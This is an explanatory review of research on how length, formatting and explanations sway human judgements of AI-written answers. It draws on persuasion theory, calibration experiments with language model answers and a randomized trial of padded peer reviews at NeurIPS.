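# Length, structure and formatting as persuasion cues in expert review of AI output

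## What is being asked and how it can be tested

In expert review of AI output, someone qualified to judge a text checks what an AI model has written before anyone relies on it. For example, a tax lawyer has ten minutes before a call to check a four-page memo on whether a client may deduct a payment. The model has divided the memo under headings, numbered the conditions for the deduction and cited eleven statutes and rulings. She doesn't have time to read them all, so she will open two or three, compare the rest with what she remembers, and form an impression of the whole memo that may come partly from how it looks.

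How large is that part, and does it make her more likely to pass a memo that is wrong? Length, headings, lists and the number of citations are surface cues, features of a text that can change while its accuracy stays the same. (Citations are a borderline case. A ruling that she opens and reads is evidence; the fact that there are eleven of them is a cue.)

Studies of these cues ask judges about correctness, quality or preference, which are easy to confuse. Correctness is whether the payment really is deductible under current rules. Quality also includes whether the memo is complete, clear and usable. Preference is which of two memos the lawyer would rather have. She may prefer the longer one because it covers exceptions the client will ask about, without thinking it more likely to be right. Arazy, Kopak and Hadar (2017), in *Heuristic Principles and Differential Judgments in the Assessment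 of Information Quality*, count accuracy, completeness, objectivity and representation among the dimensions of quality, so good formatting can legitimately raise a quality score. They also note that independent assessors agree more on some dimensions than on others. The lawyer's problem concerns perceived correctness, which is how likely a reader thinks a text is to be right, and whether that belief matches the truth.

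### Why a surface cue might persuade

One explanation is that readers can mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they read and understand a text, for a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", some in colours that were easy to read against a white background and some in colours that were harder to read. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often, but the effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has an effect of about half a standard deviation in the meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010). Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) argued in their review, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*, that ease from many different sources affects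 judgement in much the same way. Headings and short lists plausibly make a text easier to process too. But an effect of colour on judgements of single sentences about obscure towns may not carry over to a lawyer reviewing a memo that she can compare with what she knows.

A second explanation concerns the reader's effort. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message changes someone's mind. On the central route, readers weigh the arguments against their own knowledge, which requires both the motivation and the ability to think the arguments through. On the peripheral route, they avoid that work by relying on a cue, such as the author's standing or the number of arguments.

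Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues*, made nearly the same distinction, between systematic and heuristic processing. In her first experiment, 207 undergraduates read two or six arguments from a university administrator who had just praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's manner made no difference. His manner did influence students who expected to discuss something else, but the number of arguments did not. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, found a similar pattern with other materials. Argument strength mattered to students with a stake in the issue, and the source's expertise mattered to students without one.

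Length could serve as such a cue through the length heuristic, the mental shortcut of treating a longer message as better supported. In a later account of the theory, Chaiken and Ledgerwood list it beside "experts know best" among the everyday rules that can shape people's judgements without their awareness. If they are right, a reviewer's sincere assurance that the formatting did not affect her is weak evidence that it didn't.

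Petty and Cacioppo tested the idea in 1984 with an editorial for a campus policy that contained three or nine arguments, either strong or weak. According to *15 Reasons You Should Read This Article!* (Catapano, 2023), nine arguments persuaded uninvolved students more than three did, whatever their strength. Nine arguments also persuaded involved students more than three did if the arguments were strong, but less if they were weak. This suggests that attentive readers would rate a draft lower when the extra material is poor.

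The evidence for the heuristic is less consistent than this one result suggests. In Chaiken's study, the number of arguments had no effect on uninvolved students, though they could rely on the administrator's manner instead. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) also compared nine arguments with three and reported no significant main effect of number on any measure. The number of arguments is also not purely a cue, because nine arguments give a reader more information than three.

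### What the theory predicts for experts

An expert has the knowledge to weigh arguments and usually a professional reason to do so, so the two-route account predicts that surface cues will sway her less. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closest to testing this with length alone. They asked 120 psychology students to list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done to preserve it. A week or two later, each student read an interview with a biology graduate student who opposed preservation. He gave three arguments, each either about 160 words long or about half that, and the longer versions contained essentially the same information as the shorter ones.

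Among the 39 students who had listed least, the long version shifted opinion about a point and a half more than the short one on a 15-point scale. Among the 40 who had listed most, the difference was about a tenth of a point. This fits the prediction, but the statistical evidence is weak. The effect of length was significant within the least informed group, but the difference in that effect between the groups was not (p < .17). Also, a student who can list seven facts and deeds about the environment is not a specialist, and the experiment measured opinion, so it had no right or wrong answers.

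On average, students also rated the speaker as more expert after long messages, and most of this difference came from the best-informed students. When his arguments were weak, they rated his expertise 9.1 out of 15 after the long version and 6.3 after the short one, while the least informed rated him about the same at either length. This fits poorly with the idea that knowledge makes a reader indifferent to length, but it is weak evidence, because each condition had only 8 to 14 students and the groups did not differ significantly on this measure.

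Time pressure could cancel the expert's advantage. Petty and Cacioppo define ability as requiring opportunity as well as knowledge, and a motivated reader who lacks the ability "may be forced to rely on shortcut inferences". With ten minutes for eleven rulings, the tax lawyer might be in much the same position as the students who knew little. Whether hurry has this effect is less certain. In three experiments with trivia statements, a deadline of about a second did not increase the effect of repetition on judgements of truth. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) cites audit research in which irrelevant client information weakened auditors' judgements, especially those of less experienced auditors, and high time pressure reduced this effect. Hurried auditors may skip irrelevant information. A deadline might therefore make a reviewer rely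 on headings and length, or it might make her focus on the one condition on which the deduction depends.

Careful reading does not fully protect against persuasion cues. In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) gave readers strong, weak or ambiguous messages from a more or less credible source. When the evidence was ambiguous, the source's credibility influenced how even careful readers judged the arguments. The study tested credibility, not layout, but the finding may still be relevant to expert review because the questions that reach specialists are often ambiguous.

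### When the shortcut is reasonable

Length and order often accompany better content. A colleague who has worked through the exceptions will usually write more than one who has not, and an author who understands a rule can more easily set out its conditions in sequence. Chaiken treated heuristics as a way to save effort at some loss of reliability, which is often sensible. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, offers evidence that people learn such cues from experience. He proposed that readers take fluency as a sign of truth because the two tend to go together, and when he reversed that relation in a training phase, the effect on participants' judgements also reversed. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes. In their view, cues and arguments are both evidence, and a reader draws conclusions from either in the same way.

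Giving more arguments can also count against a writer. In three experiments that Catapano ran with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, giving more arguments or reviews for a coffee brand or a restaurant made the writer seem more expert but also more biased. These impressions had opposite effects on persuasion, which rose slightly or not at all.

The reasonable shortcut therefore relies on a correlation between a memo's form and its correctness. The lawyer learned this correlation mostly from human authors, and writing a long, orderly memo takes them effort. A language model can produce one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. How much the correlation weakens in AI drafts is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by model or kind of question. Structure can also help her directly, because a numbered list of conditions is easier to check against the statute than the same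 conditions run together in a paragraph.

### Accepting more drafts and telling them apart

A cue can change a reviewer's decisions without changing her accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right drafts and 40% of the wrong ones. When the same content is better formatted, she accepts 95% and 60%. She makes 84 correct decisions in both cases, but with better formatting she accepts 12 wrong drafts instead of 8.

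| | Original format | Better format |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 72 | 76 |
| Right drafts rejected | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |

The reviewer now accepts four more flawed drafts and rejects four fewer sound ones, so the share of correct decisions is unchanged. Researchers who reported only that share would miss the 50% increase in errors reaching the client. The overall result is worse wherever accepting a flawed draft does more harm than rechecking a sound one.

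The totals tie at 84 only because right drafts outnumber wrong ones four to one. Better formatting gains 5 correct decisions per 100 right drafts and loses 20 per 100 wrong ones. If 90 of the 100 drafts were right, her correct decisions would rise from 87 to 89.5 on average, but she would also accept more wrong drafts, 6 instead of 4. If 50 were right, her correct decisions would fall from 75 to 67.5. Persuasive formatting can therefore look beneficial when the model is more accurate.

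The reviewer has become worse at telling right drafts from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination, and readier to accept drafts in general. The simplest measure of discrimination is the gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong drafts, which shrinks from 50 percentage points to 35. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for decisions of this kind, measures it as d′ = z(acceptance rate for right drafts) − z(acceptance rate for wrong drafts), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. By this measure discrimination falls only from 1.53 to 1.39, while her threshold for accepting any draft drops by about 0.4 standard deviations, so most of the damage comes from the lower threshold. To compute either measure, researchers must know which drafts were wrong, so many of them use planted errors, which are mistakes they put into a text to see whether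 reviewers catch them.

### What each design can prove

The strongest design changes the cue and holds the content fixed. Researchers write two versions of a draft, assign them to reviewers at random and compare the verdicts, as in the trial of padded peer reviews at a machine learning conference, described below. Random assignment lets them attribute a difference in verdicts to the cue, for those readers and texts. Keeping the content fixed is hard because padding should add no new information, but extra words tend to bring extra detail. Wood and colleagues had pretest readers rate their long and short arguments for strength and ease of comprehension before using them. If every draft is correct, the experiment can show whether the cue changes acceptance or ratings, but not whether it changes discrimination, the reviewers' ability to tell correct drafts from incorrect ones.

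Regression works on existing texts. Researchers collect judgements of many answers, measure features such as length and headings, and estimate how much each feature predicts the verdict after controlling for quality. They can cover thousands of real answers this way. The result is an association, and its reliability depends on how well they measure quality. If longer answers tend to be better in ways the researchers don't measure, that difference will show up as an effect of length.

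Field records show what reviewers do in real work, for instance how often doctors send a drafted reply unchanged. These reviewers face real stakes and time pressure, which laboratory studies can't fully reproduce. But nobody has assigned the formatting at random, and the records rarely show which drafts were wrong, because an error that everyone missed looks the same in them as a correct draft.

Much of the research on AI answers uses pairwise comparison, in which a judge chooses between two answers to the same question. The standard model for such choices is logistic:

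P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + b·d)))

Here q is the difference in quality between A and B, d is the difference in the cue (say, in hundreds of words) and b is the weight that judges give the cue. When b is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of each choice depends only on the relative strength of the two options. If the answers are equally good and b·d is 0.5, judges choose the longer one 62% of the time. If the longer one is worse by 0.5, the cue exactly offsets the difference in quality and judges choose each answer half the time.

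The equation also shows why some designs give stronger evidence than others. When A and B are the same answer at two lengths, q is zero by construction, so researchers can calculate b directly from the judges' choices. If 60% of judges pick the version with 100 extra words, b is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When a study uses existing answers, q is unknown. If each extra 100 words adds an amount c of real merit that the researchers have not measured, their regression will estimate b + c, and collecting more votes will not separate the two.

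Engineers use the same model, usually without the separate term for the cue, to train reward models, which learn from human choices to score a chatbot's answers. In this model, q stands for whatever the judges value apart from the cue. That need not be correctness, and the better of two answers can still be wrong. The model also describes a choice between two answers, while the tax lawyer has only one memo to review.

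## Longer explanations and confidence in wrong answers

Some experiments put people in roughly the tax lawyer's position. Participants judge whether AI answers are right, one at a time, and the researchers know which ones are. This measures perceived correctness directly. But most participants are not specialists, and many could not have answered the questions themselves, so they depend on the explanation more than a lawyer who knows some tax law would.

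### One answer explained at three lengths

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues ran the main experiments on length, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants had multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that runs from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others had trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. All three models are now well out of date.

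In the first experiment, 122 participants read the model's default explanations. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned internally to its answer. Participants never saw this probability.

They made the comparison in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: of the answers that someone rates at 80%, 80% should be right. To measure how far people or models depart from it, the researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

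ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |conf_m − acc_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, conf_m is the average confidence in that bin, and acc_m is the share of its answers that were right. If participants average 90% confidence in a bin where 60% of answers are right, the bin adds 0.3 times its share of all answers to the error. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's.

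The measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's AUC.

| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, participants | AUC, model | AUC, participants |
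|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants did little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by overestimating the model. Question selection could have contributed, because the researchers picked questions to cover the full range of the model's confidence. This lowered the model's accuracy on the trivia questions from 85% to 63%, so anyone going by its usual accuracy would have expected too much. But selection probably isn't the main reason, since the calibration gap was smallest on the trivia questions.

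The second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the length of the explanations. After the model had answered, the researchers prompted it to explain its answer, either with no length limit or with the added instruction "Use as few words as possible". A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Median lengths were 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model, and 9 for the version without reasons. The researchers also varied how sure the wording sounded, and rotated the versions so that each question appeared about equally often in every one.

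Participants were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after the bare sentence. The first comparison has a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data are 25 times as probable if length makes a difference as if it makes none. The answer was the same at every length, so the extra words could not have made it more accurate. They also didn't help participants spot wrong answers. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the Bayes factor moderately favoured no difference.

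Steyvers and colleagues infer that participants read superficially and used length as a cue. The experiment doesn't isolate this length heuristic, because the model wrote the long and short explanations separately, so they could differ in substance as well as length. In one published example, about two carts that collide and stick together, the short "not sure" explanation named A as the answer and then ended by naming D, while the long one kept to A. It also isn't obviously a mistake for a reader to become more confident when given a reason instead of none. The better supported conclusion is that more explanation raised participants' confidence without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

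The presence of an explanation may matter as much as its length. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people a table of facts and an AI prediction, and asked them to make predictions of their own, such as whether a student had passed a course. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, with similar average lengths across styles. Explanations made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but no style significantly changed their accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

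Readers can use a cue well when it tracks accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models. They chose the cut-offs on the same data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is, though for GPT-3.5 the average over all possible cut-offs was also better than the result with the default explanations.

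### Planted errors in shorter and longer answers

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested people more like the reviewers this report is about. Their 24 participants worked in finance, consulting, healthcare, public administration and other fields, and ranged from entry-level staff to partners. Each judged 15 answers by ChatGPT to items adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use in hiring. A typical item asks whether a statement depends on an assumption. The answers were 42 to 150 words long and gave step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers planted errors in seven of the answers by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning.

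The researchers sorted the answers into thirds by word count and estimated how often participants would judge each kind correctly:

| Length | Right answers accepted (95% interval) | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% (53–85) | 24.5% (13–42) |
| Medium | 81.1% (72–88) | 54.2% (36–71) |
| Long | 79.5% (54–93) | 30.7% (17–49) |

On these estimates, participants accepted short answers slightly more often when they were wrong (75.5%) than when they were right (71.5%). They accepted medium and long answers more often when the answers were right, by 35 percentage points for medium answers and about 10 for long ones.

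Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium length would work best, and they describe it as a potential "sweet spot". The result is weak evidence about the effect of length, because the researchers grouped ChatGPT's answers to different items by length afterwards instead of testing the same answer at three lengths. The seven flawed answers were split across three groups, so each estimate in the right-hand column depends on only two or three items. If one medium answer contained an obvious contradiction, it could account for much of the difference. The statistical model allows for some items being harder than others, but with so few it cannot reliably separate an item's difficulty from the effect of its length. The intervals are also wide, and the one for medium answers overlaps both of the others.

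The low detection rates are more informative than the differences between short and long answers. A careful reader could have caught every error by comparing the last line with the reasoning above it. Some participants noticed "a switch at the end", but most missed the errors at both lengths. Similarly, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found in experiments that readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning behind it was faulty.

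### Arguments for and against the answer

If an explanation makes readers accept answers too readily, one remedy is to have a model argue against the answer as well as for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with 125 high-school graduates and problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

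The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the working that the model writes out before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace in under 250 words. The other two groups saw explanations that a second model wrote after R1 had answered. One group got a one-sided explanation, with up to 250 words on why the answer was right, and the other got a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it.

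Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that participants judged correct.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
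| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

The two-sided format had the lowest false trust, and participants who saw it accepted the fewest wrong answers. False trust also depends on the share of answers that are wrong, which was half here. If 80 in 100 had been right, as in the earlier tax example, the same acceptance rates would have given false trust of about 15% with two-sided explanations and 18% with the answer alone.

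Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures don't clearly support this. False trust was highest when participants saw no explanation, and traces widened the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers as much as two-sided explanations did. With traces, participants accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while with two-sided explanations they accepted somewhat more right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones, which is better if missing an error would be serious.

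Most of these differences could also be due to chance. The 95% interval for false trust runs from 32% to 50% for the two-sided format and from 38% to 57% for the answer alone. The best evidence for the remedy is the comparison with one-sided explanations, which raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of 1.73 (interval 1.11 to 2.70). But a simpler comparison of the two rates gives an interval that includes no difference.

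A two-sided explanation could be twice as long as a one-sided one, yet participants who read it accepted fewer answers. Extra text apparently doesn't raise acceptance when half of it is an argument against the answer. But participants liked two-sided explanations less, calling 72% of them helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 83% of one-sided explanations and 57% of traces.

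In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. With no help, they were right 59% of the time. ChatGPT's one-sided explanations raised this to 74% and passages from Wikipedia to 73%, but the passages took two and a half times as long to read. When ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy was 35% with its one-sided explanations, 49% with no help and 54% with the passages. Two-sided explanations reduced this over-reliance, but overall they were no better than the passages at improving accuracy.

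### Readers who can check the answer

These effects are probably a different size in experts. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had little knowledge to check the explanations against. When they answered the questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% were no better than the rest at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but a layperson's self-rating is weak evidence of how a specialist would perform.

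Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew how to solve each problem. Those who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly when they saw no explanation, 64% with a reasoning trace and 62% with a two-sided explanation. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly with no explanation, 59% with a trace and 57% with a two-sided explanation. So explanations may help readers who can't check an answer and distract those who can. But the 64% and 62% appear to come from only about a dozen judgements each. Those who claimed to know the answer also had to give their own before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them from being misled.

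Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test to judge answers to competition-style maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four judgements in 152, so the justification made no clear difference for readers able to do the maths.

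Professional experience reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 76% for Prolific participants. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant text, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Knowledge may protect readers mainly by letting them recognise false details. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to read short descriptions of pictures and decide which of two writers knew more about the subject. All of them favoured the writer who gave more specific details. Those who knew little about the subject gave credit for false details too, while the more knowledgeable marked writers down for them. The descriptions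 were written by people and had a median length of seven words, so the task was quite different from reviewing an AI-written memo. But the result suggests that the lawyer's protection depends on which details she can recognise as false, and may not extend to the rulings she hasn't opened.

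## Padded peer reviews at a machine learning conference

Most readers in the experiments so far lacked the knowledge to check what they read. Scientific peer review allows a test with readers who have that knowledge. In a peer review, an expert lists the strengths and weaknesses of a submitted paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it. A meta-reviewer then reads several reviews of the same paper and recommends a decision.

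In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate peer reviews at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The study included a randomized trial in which some experts saw reviews that the researchers had padded.

### Ten reviews at two lengths

The researchers chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand, trying not to improve it. They turned the headings on the review form into opening sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and spelled out the multiple-choice ratings in words. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

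An invented example shows the method. Suppose a reviewer wrote:

> The method is new and the proofs are clear, but the authors test it on only two small datasets, so I doubt it would work in a hospital.

The padded version might read:

> I will now discuss the strengths and weaknesses of this paper, which proposes a faster way to sort medical images. Its strengths, in my view, are that the method is new and the proofs are clear. I turn next to its weaknesses. The main one concerns the experiments: the authors test the method on only two small datasets, so I doubt that it would work in a hospital. I have therefore rated soundness as fair and presentation as good.

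The 458 evaluators were unpaid volunteers who had worked on other papers at the conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers. The researchers matched them to papers similar to their own publications. Each evaluator received the paper and, at random, either the original or the padded review. About 23 people rated each version of each review. They knew the study was about how people evaluate reviews, but not that it concerned length.

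### What padding did to the ratings

Evaluators gave each review an overall score from 1 ("very low") to 7 ("exceptional"). The average rose from 3.73 for the originals, just below "good", to 4.29 for the padded versions, just above it.

The main measure of the effect, τ, uses only the order of the ratings. The researchers paired every rating of a long version with every rating of the short version of the same review, and calculated how often the long one scored higher, counting ties as half:

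τ = Σ_p Σ [1(x_long > x_short) + ½ · 1(x_long = x_short)] / Σ_p (|L_p| × |S_p|)

Here p runs over the ten papers, and L_p and S_p are the sets of ratings for the long and short versions. The inner sum runs over all pairs of one long-version rating and one short-version rating for a paper, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If two people gave a long version 5 and 4, and two others gave the short one 4 and 3, the long version would be rated higher in three of the four pairs and tie in one, so τ would be 3.5/4, or 0.875. A value of 0.5 means no effect.

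The result of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen rating of a long version had a 64% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen rating of the short one, with ties decided by a coin toss. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, the difference is about half a standard deviation, similar in size to the effect of repetition on judgements of truth.

Evaluators also said how far they agreed with four statements about the review, on a 5-point scale:

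| What evaluators rated | τ (95% interval) | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.64 (0.60–0.69) | +0.56 |
| Coverage: deals with all required aspects | 0.71 (0.66–0.76) | +0.83 |
| Constructiveness: gives useful feedback | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) | +0.37 |
| Substantiation: evaluations are well supported | 0.59 (0.54–0.64) | +0.31 |
| Understanding: reviewer grasped the paper | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) | +0.25 |

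All four differences stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests. The intervals are probably too narrow for reviews in general, because they account for variation among evaluators but not among reviews. A different set of ten reviews might have shown a larger or smaller effect.

### Why padding looked like support

The rise in coverage is the easiest to explain. Under the rating form that Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) published with the preprint of *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, a review should comment on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. The original reviews graded all three at the bottom, and the padding repeated those grades in a sentence. An evaluator checking each requirement could easily have given credit for that sentence. The rating form also listed "a short and dismissive review" as an example of the lowest overall score, which may have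 led some evaluators to mark reviews down for being short.

It is less obvious why padding made the evaluations seem better supported, since the researchers had added no evidence or new arguments. Evaluators may have relied on the length heuristic. They may also have formed a better impression of the whole review and let that impression influence each score, which would fit the rise in all four ratings.

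A third possibility is that the padding looked like support for the reviewer's arguments. Evaluators used a form to judge whether a review's objective arguments were correct and grounded in the paper's content, and whether its subjective ones came with reasons. In the two pairs of reviews that the researchers published in full, the copied abstract added many specific details about the paper. The padding also linked the reviewer's criticisms to the final recommendation with words like "consequently". A reader could reasonably count that link as reasoning, even though the criticisms and the recommendation were already in the original review.

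The padding in these pairs also changed slightly more than length. In one, the researchers broke a dense paragraph of objections into several shorter ones, and both padded versions have signposts announcing each point. This may have made the reviews easier to follow. The copied abstract could also have helped evaluators who hadn't reviewed the paper themselves. So some of the effect may come from structure or convenience, and the trial can't separate these from length.

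### Reviewers and meta-reviewers

Meta-reviewers might be harder to impress with padding because they have to weigh other people's reviews. Padding raised the overall scores they gave by 0.39 points (p = 0.04), compared with 0.58 for reviewers (p < 0.0001).

The trial doesn't establish that reviewers and meta-reviewers differ in their susceptibility to padding. The p-values differ largely because there were fewer meta-reviewers. τ was 0.61 for meta-reviewers and 0.65 for reviewers, and the published intervals imply that the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.15. There is reasonable evidence that padding influenced both groups, but meta-reviewers could be less susceptible than reviewers, equally susceptible or slightly more susceptible.

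### Quality, correctness and stakes

The tax lawyer has to decide whether a memo is right, whereas the evaluators at NeurIPS judged how good a review was. The researchers did not establish whether the reviews' criticisms were correct. The rating for substantiation comes closest to measuring perceived correctness, but it also covers other things, such as whether the reviewer gave reasons. The trial therefore shows that padding can make experts think better of a text, but not that it makes them believe a false one.

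It also can't show whether padding makes evaluators worse at telling good reviews from bad ones. If padding added the same 0.56 points to every review, evaluators who saw only padded reviews could rank them as well as unpadded ones. Padding would cause trouble when padded reviews compete with concise ones, or when a review has to reach a fixed score. Conferences that reward reviewers for good ratings would create both situations. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, propose such a scheme and suggest a length limit, because reviewers might otherwise write at length about a paper's strengths to please its authors.

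People wrote all the texts in the trial, including the padding. Evaluators had no reason to suspect otherwise and may have taken a long review as a sign of a colleague's effort, whereas length doesn't indicate effort in a memo written by a model.

The evaluators' ratings also had no consequences for anyone. The two-route account predicts that even knowledgeable readers will rely on cues when little is at stake, so the result doesn't contradict its prediction that motivated experts will resist them.

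But a personal stake can introduce bias too. Goldberg and colleagues also studied how authors rated reviews of their own papers. They found 418 pairs of reviews, one favourable and one unfavourable, that the same author had rated for the same paper and that were similar in length and in their scores from other evaluators. Authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average, about two and a half times the effect of padding. The lawyer has better incentives than these authors, because she will suffer if she misses an error, but she may still want the answer to be yes if that is what her client hopes to hear.

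### When longer reviews are better

Preferring longer reviews would make sense if they were better. Authors at a 2012 computer vision conference found longer reviews slightly more helpful, but the same bias could explain that. Citations provide a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the review.

Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, found that articles with longer reviewers' reports received more citations, and concluded that thorough reviewing improves papers. In the journal version, *On The Peer Review Reports: Does Size Matter?* (2024), which covers 57,482 publications, the association became significant only from 947 words. The median report had 302 words, and only about 9% had more than 1,000. The average review lengths in the NeurIPS trial, 268 and 755 words, are both below that threshold, so this study gives little reason to prefer the longer versions,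 even if their length had not come from padding.

The causal claim is also uncertain. Maddi and Miotti had only one report for most articles and didn't know which round of review it came from. Reviewers may write more about papers that interest them, and those papers might have attracted more citations anyway. They also quote a caution from Publons, the company that supplied the data: "Great reviews can be short and concise."

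There is better evidence that experts notice substance. Callaham and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for a medical journal a fictitious manuscript with planted flaws. Among the 124 who reviewed it, those whose reviews editors had rated higher on average tended to report more of the flaws (r = 0.53). This is compatible with the effect of padding, because ratings can reflect both substance and length. Reviewers who report more flaws probably also write longer reviews, so length itself may have helped editors identify the better reviewers.

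### Later conferences and AI-written reviews

No one appears to have directly replicated the padding trial, with either human or AI-written reviews. In the closest follow-up, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), Kim, Deng and colleagues studied another large machine learning conference, ICML 2026. They randomly switched 1,686 papers to a policy that barred reviewers from using language models, and left 15,191 under one that allowed many reviewers limited use. Area chairs, as ICML calls its meta-reviewers, rated the reviews as part of the real conference. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 250 characters longer and scored 0.08 higher on a standardized scale.

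The NeurIPS trial inspired the researchers to check whether length could explain the difference in ratings between the policies. An extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher, and adjusting for length cut the difference to 0.04. They describe this analysis as exploratory, since longer reviews may also have been better.

At that rate, the roughly 3,000 characters of padding at NeurIPS would raise a rating by about 0.6 standard deviations, close to the half a standard deviation found in the trial. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation assumes the trend continues far beyond the usual differences in length at ICML. But it suggests that a bias of the size found at NeurIPS could account for much of the association, even among area chairs doing their normal job.

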